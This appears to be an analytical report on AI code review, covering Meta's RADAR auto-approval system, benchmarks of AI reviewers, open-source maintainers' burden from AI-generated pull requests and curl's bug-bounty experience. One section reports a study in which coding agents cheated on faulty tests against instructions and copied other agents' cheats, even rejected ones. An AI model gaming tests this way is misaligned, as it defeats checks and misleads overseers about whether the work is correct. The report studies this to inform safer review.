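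AI reviewers may not need to be as good as people. Many of the changes that go through code review are routine, such as deleting unused code. A company could let machines approve the changes that are unlikely to do harm and have people review the rest. This objection to the scarcity argument deserves the most weight because Meta already works this way on a very large scale.

### How changes skip human review at Meta

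*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) explains why the company looked for an alternative to human review. Over one year, the number of lines in the average change that a person merged grew by 105.9%, and the number of changes per developer grew by 51%, so there were roughly three times as many lines to review per developer. Meta attributes more than 80% of the increase to AI agents. Meanwhile, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell.

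Meta's RADAR system (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review) puts each pull request, which Meta calls a "diff", through a series of checks. If a diff fails any of them, it goes to a person.

RADAR first sorts changes by author and source. Some come from people, and others from programs that make one fully specified edit in many places, such as renaming a function. Engineers approve such a program once, and its changes then skip individual review. The remaining changes come from AI, many of them from RACER, a tool that does chores by following prewritten instructions called runbooks.

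RADAR then applies its eligibility rules. A runbook qualifies only if its changes caused no production incidents (failures in the live service) in the past 60 days and people seldom reverted or rejected them. Each qualifying runbook also has a daily limit, which ranges from 10 to 2,000 changes. If a person wrote the change, RADAR checks their role and experience, and whether their team is on call when something breaks. Changes to open-source code, or to code covered by US financial-reporting law, always go to a human reviewer.

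A machine-learning model then scores each change's risk of causing an incident. Changes from runbooks with a good record pass if they are among the safest half of all changes. Other AI-written changes must be among the safest fifth, and human-written changes must by default be among the safest 5%. Each part of the company can set its own limits, and one part effectively ignores the score for automated changes.

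Next, a language model reads the code. It approves a change only if every part fits a category that Meta treats as safe, such as removing dead code or adding tests, and its confidence is at least 8 out of 10. If there is any sign of a logic error, a security problem or a large structural change, the change goes to a person. The change must also pass automatic tests before it merges. Approved AI-written changes then wait for a set time, during which someone can still stop them. Developers whose own changes pass can merge immediately and have a colleague review the code afterwards. If a change meets stricter criteria, RADAR waives the later review.

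RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000 of them. It has handled as many as 25,000 in a day, and it approves about 60% of eligible changes. If a person would have spent only five minutes on each approved change, RADAR saved about 1,250 hours of reading on its busiest day. The real saving is probably smaller, because Meta might not have produced all these changes if people had had to review them, but it is still large.

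### Why the incident rates do not show that machines review better

Changes that went through RADAR cause incidents at a fiftieth of the rate of other changes, and developers revert them at a third of the rate. RADAR takes only changes that were already unlikely to cause trouble, so these lower rates are not evidence that it reviews better than a person.

The risk score shows how much difference this selection can make. Adams and colleagues say that it can, for example, flag 10% of changes and catch 60% of those that cause incidents. Suppose that 5 of every 1,000 changes are harmful, a number chosen only for illustration:

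| | Changes | Harmful changes | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as risky | 100 | 3 | 3% |
| Not flagged | 900 | 2 | 0.22% |

Before any review, the unflagged changes are about 13 times less likely to be harmful than the flagged ones, and RADAR's other rules narrow them to an even safer group. Most of the difference in incident rates could therefore come from this selection, even if the AI reviewer caught nothing.

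With the same numbers, the approach is still attractive because it gives people more time for each change they read. If they read only the 100 flagged changes, they see three of the five harmful ones and miss the two among the other 900. If they read carefully enough to recognise two of those three, they stop two incidents. To do as well by reading all 1,000 changes, they would have to recognise two of the five with a tenth of the time for each change. A company that is short of reviewing hours may well be safer if people read only the flagged changes.

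The rates are also hard to interpret because Adams and colleagues calculate them from all the changes that RADAR reviewed, including about 204,000 that it did not land. They do not say how many of those ever merged. If none did, the revert rate per merged change would be about half the rate elsewhere, and the incident rate about a thirtieth.

A footnote offers more direct evidence. Its wording is awkward, but experts at Meta examined every incident and seem to have concluded that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. If so, the company lost nothing by skipping human review. But the experts were judging after the fact, and it is hard to say what a colleague would have noticed.

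Meta could get a better answer by sending human reviewers a random 1% of the changes RADAR approves. A sample of about 3,300 of the changes landed so far would show how often people find a serious problem that RADAR missed.

Adams and colleagues also report that RADAR reduced the median time to close a change by "over 330%". This can't be literally true, since a 100% reduction would bring the time to zero. They may mean that changes with human review take 330% longer, in which case a change that used to take 10 hours would take about 2.3, a reduction of 77%. The paper also reports a 35% reduction in the median time spent waiting for and undergoing review. Both figures compare easy changes with harder ones, so neither measures how much RADAR would speed up the same change.

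### Fewer easy reviews, more time for hard ones

Other companies are also automating review, including the one that He and colleagues studied. Assembled, which sells customer-support software, had a problem similar to Meta's. Its median wait for a first review rose from 3.5 hours in December 2025 to more than 16 hours in May 2026, according to *Code review bottlenecks* (Wang, 2026).

Assembled now has an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model review each change separately, and a third agent applies the company's approval policy. The policy excludes changes of 1,000 lines or more and anything that touches billing or permissions. Within three weeks of the full launch, the system was approving 43% of merged changes. The company merged 2.4 times as many changes as before it used agents, and the share it reverted stayed at 0.8%. Wang, the company's chief technology officer, notes that the period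 is too short to be conclusive.

The number of large merged changes grew 3.5 times, although people still had to approve nearly all of them. Wang suggests that reviewers could concentrate on the difficult changes once the small ones had left the queue. If so, AI review eases the shortage of reviewers' time without making human judgement less valuable, because reviewers spend more of their time on the changes that need their judgement.

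AI review also gives people new work, because someone has to write the approval policy, watch for attempts to game it and answer for changes that nobody read. Engineers at Assembled began to shape their changes to suit the policy. This helped in some ways, because they wrote better descriptions and split up large changes. But Wang warns that if the policy is too loose, people will use the system because it doesn't check closely.

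### How many bugs AI reviewers find

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, measured how well AI reviews code that is not preselected for low risk. (A "lights-off" factory runs without people.) They traced 1,000 bugs in 98 open-source projects back to the pull requests that introduced them. People had caught half of these bugs in review before the code merged and found the other half only afterward. AI reviewers examined the original pull requests without being told that each contained a bug.

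Claude Opus 5 identified the bug in its top five comments 71.9% of the time, at about $3 per review. Claude Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, did so 47.7% of the time. Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those discovered after merging, which the projects' own review process had missed.

Yang and colleagues also say that people alone catch 50% of the bugs, and that people and the best agent together catch 82.1%. Neither figure measures how well a person would do on a new change. The first is 50% because the researchers took half of the benchmark's bugs from human reviews. The 82.1% is that half plus the 64.2% of the other half that Opus 5 found. The test also leaves out bugs that nobody has discovered, and it does not count false alarms.

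The agents' performance fell by up to 25.5% on 800 further tasks from a large company's private code. In the open-source projects, 46.1% of the bugs were visible in the change itself, compared with 22.8% in the private code. To find the others, a reviewer had to look at other files, know the business or run the program. Like human reviewers, AI reviewers seem to be limited by how well they know the system. A company could partly overcome this by giving the AI reviewers better documentation.

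Six leading models opened the file containing the bug in 95.6% of runs but diagnosed the bug correctly in only 56.2%, so most failures came after they had opened the right file. They spent most of their time reading and ran code in only about 8% of their steps. In one case, a comment and the pull request's description both gave the code's intended behavior, and every model accepted that the code worked that way although it did something else.

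Less capable systems do much worse. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested older models, including GPT-5.2, on 174 known defects, and the best systems found about a third. Gemini Code Assist, a commercial product, found 8.1%, although judges considered 78% of its comments useful. A team that judged the product by its comments would be pleased with it and still miss most of the bugs in the team's code.

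### Wrong patches and false alarms

To replace a person, an AI reviewer has to decide whether to accept each change without rejecting too many good ones. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 review 90 patches that agents had written for Django, a web framework. All 90 had passed the original tests, but 55 were wrong by a stricter standard. At high effort, the model accepted 25 of the 55 wrong patches and rejected only 2 of the 35 correct ones.

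Shen and colleagues estimate that about a sixth of such patches are wrong in practice. Out of 1,000 patches, a reviewer with these error rates would accept about 785 correct ones and 76 wrong ones, so the share of wrong patches would fall from 16.7% before review to about 9% among those accepted. At around 12 cents a review, the filter is worthwhile, but few companies would want it as the only check on an important system.

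However, the standard may be too strict. An AI judge concluded that for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the original request may not have required the behaviour that the stricter test checked, so accepting some of them may have been reasonable. When a request leaves something open, a reviewer cannot determine what the person who wrote it wanted by checking the code more carefully.

Merge rates on GitHub look worse for AI reviewers, but they are weaker evidence. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury and Ferdous, 2026) examined pull requests from coding agents that had received comments but no formal decision. Developers merged 45.2% of those with comments only from automated reviewers and 68.4% of those with comments only from people. This doesn't show that the automated reviews caused the lower rate, because maintainers may not have commented on changes they didn't want, and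 those changes would have gone unmerged whatever the automated reviewer wrote.

Yang and colleagues conclude that companies can leave people out of review only for small changes with minor consequences. This fits mid-2026 well but may not hold for long. The share of bugs that the best model missed fell from 52% to 28% in about five months, and neither they nor Shen and colleagues tested Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. Further progress would weaken the argument that verification skill will be scarce, but more for bugs that a reviewer can recognise from the code than for faults that depend on knowledge the company has never written down.

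### Finding security flaws

AI has an especially strong record in attacking software. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting security flaws. Exploiting a flaw differs from noticing one in a pull request, but a reviewer that can attack the code can show that a suspected flaw is real.

Letting AI reviewers run the program avoids much of the trouble with false alarms. If an agent claims that a stranger can cancel another buyer's order at the online shop, it can try this on a test copy. If the attack works, the flaw is real, and nobody has to trust the agent's judgement. A failed attack is weaker evidence, because the flaw may be somewhere the agent didn't look. The agent that found serious faults in lean-zip and its supporting code ran the program about 105 million times, whereas the reviewers that Yang and colleagues tested seldom ran anything.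 AI reviewers could probably find more flaws, then, if companies paid for more testing.

Conventional scanners can also check AI-written code. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) describes how GitHub automatically searches agents' changes for known kinds of flaw, unsafe dependencies and passwords left in the code. GitHub says such checks on its own agent have prevented hundreds of potential leaks and vulnerabilities. The scanners cannot check whether code follows a shop's refund policy, but their results are not affected by how persuasively a coding agent describes its work.

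### Whether the reviewer makes the same mistakes as the writer

Bhati asks what independent evidence remains when one model writes a change and another approves it. The two models may have learned from similar data and so make the same mistakes, which researchers call correlated errors.

Suppose two reviewers each miss 30% of bugs. If their misses are independent, together they miss only 9% (0.3 × 0.3). If they miss exactly the same bugs, the second review adds nothing and they still miss 30%.

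Yang and colleagues' results allow a rough test of whether repeated AI reviews miss different bugs. One review by GPT-5.6 Sol found about 57% of the bugs and missed 43%. If three such reviews were independent, all three would miss a given bug only about 8% of the time (0.43 × 0.43 × 0.43), and together they would find about 92% of the bugs. When the researchers had another agent combine three reviews, the result contained only about 61%. The combining agent may have dropped some correct findings, but a difference this large suggests that the same bugs were hard to find each time.

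Using different models didn't help. Combined reviews from Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol found about 60% of the bugs. Many of the others probably required information that none of the three models had looked up.

Another experiment gave more support to using two different models as reviewers. For *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by a Claude model. Two reviews by that model found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, and a small Google model was no better than Claude at reviewing Claude's work. The improvement may therefore have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer, whether or not the two models miss different errors.

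Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, had models review and correct their own and each other's solutions to 116 programming problems without running the code. The results depended heavily on the reviewer. Claude Opus 4.7's corrections raised the share of GPT-5.5's solutions that worked from 71.6% to 89.7%. GPT-5.5's corrections lowered Claude's success rate from 91.4% to 82.8%, because they broke 13 working programs and repaired three. GPT-5.5 also raised its own success rate to 84.5% by reviewing its solutions, so a model can catch some of its own mistakes. Claude's review of its own work made no overall difference.

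*SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026) found no benefit when a coding agent chose among several next actions at every step. The agent solved 75.3% of its tasks with this self-checking and 75.5% without it, and the self-checking more than tripled the cost. The agent solved 77.2% when a small separate model stepped in only occasionally.

Models can also favour their own output, according to a 2024 study by Panickssery and colleagues that Song cites. This matters because even the strongest models' work can fall short. In a November 2026 report listed on Epoch AI's *AI adoption and use* page, six recent models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, attempted tasks from the research group's own work. None met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees. Neither study tested code review specifically, but together they are a reason not to let the agent that wrote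 a patch decide whether a colleague's version is better.

A different model helps most clearly when it has knowledge that the model that wrote the code lacks. In a short program, Zietsman swapped the fuel reserves that aviation rules require for jets and piston aircraft. Claude marked the swapped figures as correct in all five of its reviews, while Google's Gemini flagged the mistake every time. But no model found the broken rule about diagnosis codes in Zietsman's medical records program.

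An outside specification can supply such knowledge to any reviewer. A test scenario that stated the fuel rule caught the swapped figures, just as one had caught the diagnosis code mistake. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) cites a broader study of 2,880 scenarios. In that study, models that voted after reading the same evidence approved 62.9% of risky proposals, while a method that used independent sources approved 22.9%.

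Five AI reviewers from five companies could all miss the refund bug in the online shop's cancellation code, because nothing in the code shows when the warehouse packs its boxes. If someone writes down that buyers may not cancel a packed order, even one mediocre reviewer has a good chance of noticing the problem. A company may therefore gain more by writing down what its staff know than by paying for more AI reviews.

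### When a rejected cheat still spreads

The comparisons so far have treated the quality of incoming code as fixed, but when many agents work together, they can learn bad habits from each other's submissions. Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* tested this with programming problems that contained a faulty test, which agents could pass only by cheating, though the instructions forbade it. Teams of agents could see one another's earlier submissions and whether the system had accepted them.

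After seeing a cheat that the system had accepted, 94% of agents cheated too, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work. Models differed greatly, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases instead of cheating.

In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the submissions and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Yet 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing a cheat in the shared record, although nearly every cheat there was labeled "rejected". The rejected work showed them a way to pass the test. Each new attempt also gives the reviewer another chance to make a mistake, and an accepted cheat encourages more copying than a rejected one.

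Vaid's agents worked on artificial problems, so the rates at a company could be very different. But the result suggests a possible weakness in systems like RADAR, which rely on a runbook's record over the previous 60 days. That record could become a poor guide if agents start to copy a bad change that has already merged. Companies can reduce the risk by hiding rejected work from other agents and by warning them. In one of Vaid's experiments, the number of agents that cheated fell from 61 of 80 to 12 after one warning from an honest agent, and to 2 after a second.

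## Who bears the cost of review in open-source projects

A company can limit how many changes its agents submit, but most open-source projects invite changes from anyone. A stranger can have an agent fix a reported bug and submit the result within minutes. A maintainer, who decides what enters the project's code and is often unpaid, must then spend time judging it. When people wrote changes by hand, the contributor usually spent more time on a bad idea than the maintainer did.

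### When an open door costs more than it brings

Suppose that each useful contribution saves the maintainers four hours of their own work, and that judging any contribution, good or bad, takes them one hour. The project's average gain per contribution, in hours, is then:

**gain = 4 × acceptance rate − 1**

| Useful contributions out of 100 | Hours saved | Hours spent judging | Net gain in hours |
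|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 240 | 100 | 140 |
| 25 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 15 | 60 | 100 | −40 |

The project loses time once fewer than a quarter of the contributions are useful, but contributors have no reason to stop submitting at that point. At an acceptance rate of 15%, someone who spends five minutes on each submission gets a change merged for every 33 minutes of effort, which may seem worth it for a line on a CV. Someone who spent four hours writing each change by hand would need about 27 hours per merged change and would probably give up.

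The result depends heavily on how quickly maintainers can recognise a bad contribution, so a project loses the most time on bad contributions that look good. If maintainers needed only six minutes for each of the 85 bad ones in the last row, judging all 100 would take 23.5 hours, and the project would gain 36.5 hours instead of losing 40.

Maintainers have agents too, which makes strangers' patches less valuable. If a maintainer with an agent could produce the same change in an hour and a half, each accepted contribution would save only that much time, and the break-even acceptance rate would rise from 25% to 67%.

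*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) reports that developers merged 6,774 of 11,048 closed pull requests from agents, or 61%, across projects with at least 500 stars (GitHub's bookmarks, a rough sign of popularity). That is well above the first threshold and slightly below the second. But *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) explains that GitHub's Copilot agent starts work when a maintainer assigns it an issue, so not all of these pull requests came from outsiders. The acceptance rate for outsiders' agents may be much lower.

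### Pull requests that maintainers called slop

Developers call low-value AI-generated material "AI slop". Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, searched 10,000 popular, mature GitHub projects for pull requests with "slop" or a similar term like "ai spam" in the title or a label. Maintainers often add such words when they reject a contribution. One of the researchers checked the 1,959 matches by hand and removed 173 that were unrelated to AI slop, which left 1,786.

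The earliest pull request that a maintainer called "slop" dates from July 2024. Contributors opened 13 such pull requests in September 2025, 342 in May 2026 and 335 in July 2026, when the data end. Only 76 of the 10,000 projects had any, and two of them, Hugging Face's Transformers library and the Python toolkit Click, accounted for 42% of the total. The true number is certainly higher, because many maintainers close a bad pull request without calling it slop. Part of the increase may come from the word becoming fashionable.

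The typical slop pull request was small, adding 33 lines and changing two files. Maintainers merged fewer than 1%, but they applied the label "slop" to changes they didn't want, so this rate is weak evidence about AI contributions in general. They closed half of the rejected ones within about six and a half hours. This is elapsed time, not time spent reviewing, but it suggests that they dismissed many quickly.

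In 439 cases, maintainers gave no reason, and in 117 they said only that the change looked AI-generated. Such quick rejections save maintainers time but harm any contributor they have misjudged. Only 4.1% of the contributors protested, but this is weak evidence that the maintainers were right, because a discouraged newcomer may leave without objecting.

Banning repeat offenders would not help much. The 1,786 pull requests came from 1,074 people, most of whom submitted only one. At Transformers, 298 people submitted 454.

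### Agents' pull requests with no recorded review

Most pull requests by AI agents seem to get no review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 of them from AIDev, a dataset of agents' work on GitHub. It found no recorded review for 61%, only AI reviews for 23%, and some human participation for 16%.

Much of this reflects which projects use agents. In projects where the researchers also had human-written pull requests, 29% of the agents' pull requests had no recorded review, compared with 35% of the human ones. People took part in reviewing about 30% of each group. The researchers also counted every pull request without comments as unreviewed, although a maintainer may have read and approved it silently. The 61% therefore doesn't show how much agent-written code maintainers accepted without reading.

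The bigger difference was in what people wrote. In the same projects, 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, for example to fix a failing check, compared with under 2% on human-written pull requests. A maintainer who tells an agent how to repair its change is doing part of the author's job as well as reviewing.

### What reviewers want before they start

Reviewers say they object more to contributors skipping the groundwork than to their using AI. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, recruited through open-source projects and LinkedIn. More than three-quarters had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests. When asked about newcomers who seem to submit AI-written changes and then disappear, only 12.6% said they would close a pull request because it looked like unmodified AI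 output, while 55.6% said they would first ask the contributor to show that they understood the change.

The most common reasons for postponing or skipping a review were a vague, generic AI-written description (65%), a very large undivided change (51%), and missing tests for changed behaviour (51%). Before starting a review, 42% of respondents wanted evidence that a known person would maintain the code. The contributor can do most of this work, but the reviewer has to do whatever is left, which Rahman and colleagues call "reviewability debt". One respondent felt that contributors who leave this work undone treat the reviewer as "a human debugger".

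Authorship still mattered. The researchers asked respondents how likely they were to accept, without asking for more explanation, various changes that had passed the automatic tests. For a refactor, which reorganises code without changing what it does, 52% were likely to accept a person's work and 20% an AI's. The survey probably overstates this gap, because the question about AI always came second and put more emphasis on human explanation.

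Some distrust is reasonable because tests rarely prove that a refactor preserves behavior. Reviewers therefore rely partly on the author having thought the change through, and a fluent description no longer shows that anyone has. But respondents may also have wanted to appear fair. Maintainers rejected 117 pull requests only because they looked AI-generated, which shows that some reviewers are less patient in practice.

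### When Copilot reviews first

An AI reviewer could save maintainers time, or its quick feedback could attract more contributions for them to judge. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) studied GitHub's Copilot reviewer, which became available in February 2025. The tool comments on pull requests, but a person still decides whether to merge them.

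The data cover 3,937 projects, written mainly in Python, from March 2024 to February 2026. Xu and colleagues used a staggered difference-in-differences design, as did the studies of review in companies. They measured how things changed for 689 maintainers after Copilot began reviewing pull requests they handled, and compared this with the change for maintainers who had no Copilot reviews at that point, including 1,902 who never had any.

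With Copilot, maintainers reviewed about 10% more pull requests, and each had about 14% more review comments. Pull requests from human accounts jumped in the first month, then fell back to their earlier level and eventually below the control group's. Those from bots rose steadily. Nearly all of these bots were simple programs that follow fixed rules, such as updating a component to its latest version, so this was not a wave of coding agents. (People may have used agents through their own accounts, which the study could not detect.)

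Xu and colleagues conclude that contributors welcomed the AI reviewer at first and later contributed less. But they counted the pull requests each maintainer reviewed, not all those submitted. If maintainers gradually left more of the easy pull requests to Copilot, the count would fall even if contributors were as active as ever. Maintainers may also have turned to Copilot just as they became busy, which would produce the same early jump in the count. The study is good reason to doubt that an AI reviewer automatically reduces maintainers' work, but it is weaker evidence that AI review drives contributors away.

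### How curl's false reports became real ones

curl, a tool for transferring data, has perhaps thirty billion installations, in phones, cars and online services among other places. From 2019 the project paid people who reported security flaws. More than 15% of the reports used to describe real vulnerabilities, but in 2025 the share fell below 5%, as curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, explains in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026).

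In July 2025 Stenberg estimated that each vulnerability report to curl occupied three or four people, often for half an hour each and sometimes for as long as three hours. At the low end, three people would spend a combined hour and a half on each report. The team would then spend about 10 hours for every real vulnerability if 15% of reports were valid, and 30 hours if 5% were. Some of the team's seven members might have only three hours a week for curl.

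The project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026. Some AI-assisted reports had been useful even while slop was still arriving. Stenberg wrote in his weekly email *Daniel's week* (13 December 2025) that people had used AI tools to find all three vulnerabilities then awaiting publication. By April 2026, the share of reports that the team confirmed had returned to about 15–16%, according to daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*, which summarises another of Stenberg's posts. In October, Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that slop had practically disappeared since the spring, although every recent report had involved AI. Ending the rewards may have helped, but better AI tools probably explain much of the change.

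The team's workload still grew. In May the project was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, and Stenberg wrote in *The pressure* (2026) that he spent almost every working day on them. For a stretch in October, about ten arrived each day. A maintainer can dismiss an invented report after finding that the function it names doesn't exist. For a real bug, the team has to work out whether an attacker could use it, how serious it is and when it entered the code. This takes hours to days, and better reports take longer, according to Stenberg's slides for *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026).

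In November curl received 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once from OSS-Scanner, a free service in which Anthropic uses AI to search open-source code. Stenberg gives the team's verdicts in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026):

| The team's verdict | Claims |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The suggested fix in the last case would have created the vulnerability it was meant to prevent. Still, 41 of the 45 claims identified a real problem. By comparison, the team had found no bug of any kind in about 65% of the first 477 reports to the reward programme, most of which predated the AI boom.

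Only 11% of the claims were vulnerabilities, partly because curl had recently raised its standard for what counts as one. Most were also theoretical problems that no user had run into. At curl, AI has become good at finding code that misbehaves but is still poor at judging whether the misbehaviour matters, which requires knowing how people use the software. Accurate reports can therefore leave maintainers with more work than false ones did. Fixing 41 small problems improves curl, but Stenberg may reconsider taking part if the findings remain so trivial.

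### Who pays for each remedy

Projects have tried several ways to protect their maintainers' time, and most of them move the cost to someone else.

| Remedy | Who bears more of the cost | What an honest newcomer faces |
|---|---|---|
| Closing to outsiders | Outsiders, and the project when it loses good changes | No way in without a member's support |
| Disclosure of AI use | Contributors who tell the truth | A warier review |
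| Proof of testing | The contributor | Extra work, but no need for contacts |
| Reputation | People without a record | Suspicion at the start |
| AI triage | Whoever pays for the computing, and anyone it wrongly rejects | A quick answer, perhaps without a person to appeal to |
| Handling security reports in public | Volunteers who help, and users | An easier way to take part |

GitHub now lets maintainers turn off pull requests or limit how many an outsider may have open. Some communities accept newcomers only if someone they trust vouches for them. A limit is gentler than either of the other measures, because a good contributor only has to wait. In January, Stenberg thought automatic tests protected curl from bad pull requests. But after a steep rise in AI-assisted ones, the project cut its limit to two per person, according to *Daniel's week* for 24 October 2026.

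Disclosing AI use does little to reduce the work of reviewing. Only 14% of the slop pull requests in Raskin and colleagues' study disclosed it from the start. Because reviewers are warier of AI-written changes, a disclosure rule can also put honest contributors at a disadvantage to those who stay silent.

Requiring proof of testing is fairer because it returns work to the person who chose to submit the change. The best proof is hard to fake and easy to check, such as a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new. A pasted log is weaker evidence because it can be made up, as the debugging session in one false report to curl was. A link to a reported issue is too easy to provide, since two-thirds of the slop pull requests had one. Agents can now write a working demonstration of a bug in a prompt or two, so requiring one may no longer deter many people, but it still spares the maintainer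 from establishing that the bug exists.

Reputation systems are hardest on newcomers and easy for spammers to avoid. On HackerOne, the platform that curl uses for security reports, someone with a damaged reputation can open a new account. Among Rahman and colleagues' respondents, 82% gave great weight to whether a newcomer responds professionally to feedback during review, while only 23% gave great weight to an active GitHub profile. Other people's slop may already be making it harder for newcomers to get their work merged. Rahman and colleagues cite a study of 294 projects by Afroz and colleagues, which estimated that the merge rate for one-time contributors was 18% lower than it would otherwise have been, though worse contributions could also explain that fall.

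Some people have suggested charging a fee for each report and refunding it if the report is valid. This would make careless reporters pay, but Stenberg objects that international payments and disputes would create more work and that a fee would deter some people with real findings.

Since 26 October, curl has handled reports of low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in public so that more people can help. Stenberg acknowledges in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) that each report takes as much work as before and that attackers get slightly more time to exploit a flaw. Users therefore bear part of the burden as added risk. Stenberg would like more of the companies that depend on curl, which are among those who benefit most, to pay for developers.

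### When the author and the reviewer share an employer

A company pays for both the five minutes an author spends with an agent and the hour a colleague spends on review, so it has a reason to refuse changes that cost more to review than they are worth. Managers can also require authors to test their work first. The company knows who the authors are, and most of them will still be there next month to fix any problems they caused.

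These advantages disappear if the company rewards only the author, for example by setting a target for merged pull requests. The reviewer is then in much the same position as a maintainer reviewing a stranger's code, except that the reviewer is paid. The company could correct this by counting review time as time spent by the author's team, so that a change that took five minutes to generate and an hour to review would count as 65 minutes of work.

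The overload in open source suggests what may happen to a team that maintains code the whole company shares. If every other department's agents can send that team unlimited changes, its engineers are in nearly the same position as curl's maintainers. The overload is a poor guide to how scarce review will be in a company that counts the cost of both writing and reviewing changes.

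## What the skill consists of and how people acquire it

A company that accounts for review time still needs people who can review well. If reviewing well requires more than programming experience and time, moving senior developers to review work will not be enough.

### The abilities behind a good check

Checking combines at least seven abilities. Most of them overlap with programming skills, but checking uses them differently, and AI helps much more with some than with others.

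| Ability | How checking differs from writing | What AI can already do |
|---|---|---|
| Reading unfamiliar code | The author starts from a purpose, while the reviewer has to work it out | Explain code quickly, but sometimes wrongly |
| Knowing the system around it | The author needs to know the parts a change uses, the reviewer also the parts it could break | Search all the code, but not find what nobody wrote down |
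| Knowing what users need | The author can follow the specification, while the checker has to notice that it is wrong | Ask about unclear requests, if someone can answer |
| Imagining failures | The author tries to make the code work, the checker to make it fail | Try millions of damaged inputs and attack a test copy |
| Designing tests | The checker has to know the right result without relying on the code | Write many tests, some of which pass on broken code |
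| Stating properties precisely | Code describes how to get a result, a property what must be true of every result | Specify many contest problems correctly, but often omit requirements in real projects |
| Deciding where to look | The author works through the whole change, while the reviewer has to ration attention | Score changes by risk |

AI helps most when the answer is in the code or in public documentation. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) draws on 13 interviews with junior developers. In 12 of them, the developers no longer needed to ask senior colleagues about syntax, libraries or how to implement something, because AI answered those questions. They still asked about project conventions, business rules and system design.

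AI reviewers have the same difficulty with specialist knowledge. One test in *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) involved a function that used the wrong method to estimate a rate between two known values. All five AI reviews noted that the data might not be sorted, but they missed the error in the method and declared the code correct.

A reviewer who notices a problem must also judge whether it matters. When Shen and colleagues had the smaller Claude Haiku model review patches at high effort, it accepted 28 wrong ones, including 16 whose defect it had identified in its review. It may have treated the behaviour in question as something the original request didn't require. curl's maintainers face the same kind of decision when someone accurately reports a bug that no user has run into.

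Deciding where to look becomes more important as changes get larger, because a reviewer with an hour for 1,000 lines has less than four seconds per line. A reviewer often knows which parts of the code a colleague tends to rush, and can ask the colleague about anything odd. JetBrains' *Our Framework for Reviewing AI-Generated Code* (2026) points out that an AI model presents every line with the same apparent confidence. JetBrains, which sells programming tools, suggests marking the risky parts of each change. It developed the idea with 17 practitioners and surveyed 43 more professionals, but this work doesn't show that the marks would help reviewers find more faults.

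Knowing something about the author can also mislead reviewers. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026), 447 Microsoft engineers reviewed the same four pieces of code with different labels. They rated the code lower for quality, readability and security when the label described the author as junior. A label saying the author had used AI made no detectable difference, perhaps because nearly all the engineers used AI themselves.

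### Approving code without understanding it

Someone can have all these abilities and still approve a change without using them. Spinellis (2026), in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, argues that writing code has a built-in safeguard that reviewing lacks. For example, a developer adding gift-card refunds to the online shop's code by hand will probably get stuck without understanding how the code records payments. But a reviewer who receives the finished change from an agent, with every test passing, can mistakenly believe they understand it and approve it.

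The reviewer therefore has to judge their own understanding, and people are often bad at this. Spinellis cites research in which people believed they understood devices such as sewing machines and photocopiers much better than they did. Inexperienced programmers may be the most likely to overestimate their understanding, because people need some knowledge of a subject to notice what they don't know about it. AI-written code makes the problem worse because it often looks plausible even when it is wrong, and people tend to trust automated systems too readily.

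Reviewers could always approve a colleague's code without understanding it, but the colleague usually understood it. If an agent writes the change, perhaps nobody does. Human programmers didn't always understand their own code either. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) describes a long-standing habit among people who program as a sideline to their main job of adjusting code they don't fully understand until the output looks right.

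Writing code also shows people where it is likely to go wrong. *The bottleneck isn't writing code anymore. It's understanding it*, by a developer whose agent produced 50,000 lines for one feature, argues that a reviewer misses the unusual cases that an author discovers while writing the code. A reviewer can find some of them by trying to break the code, but has to choose to do so.

### How many faults people find

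Finding faults has always been a secondary part of code review. Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, cite research by Beller and colleagues in which only about 15% of the changes from reviews concerned what the code did. Most improved its structure or documentation. Houck (2026), in *What are code reviews even for?*, describes a 2016 Microsoft study of 911 developers, only 26% of whom always wrote a detailed description of the code they submitted. Reviewers also often argued about minor points and left serious ones unexamined.

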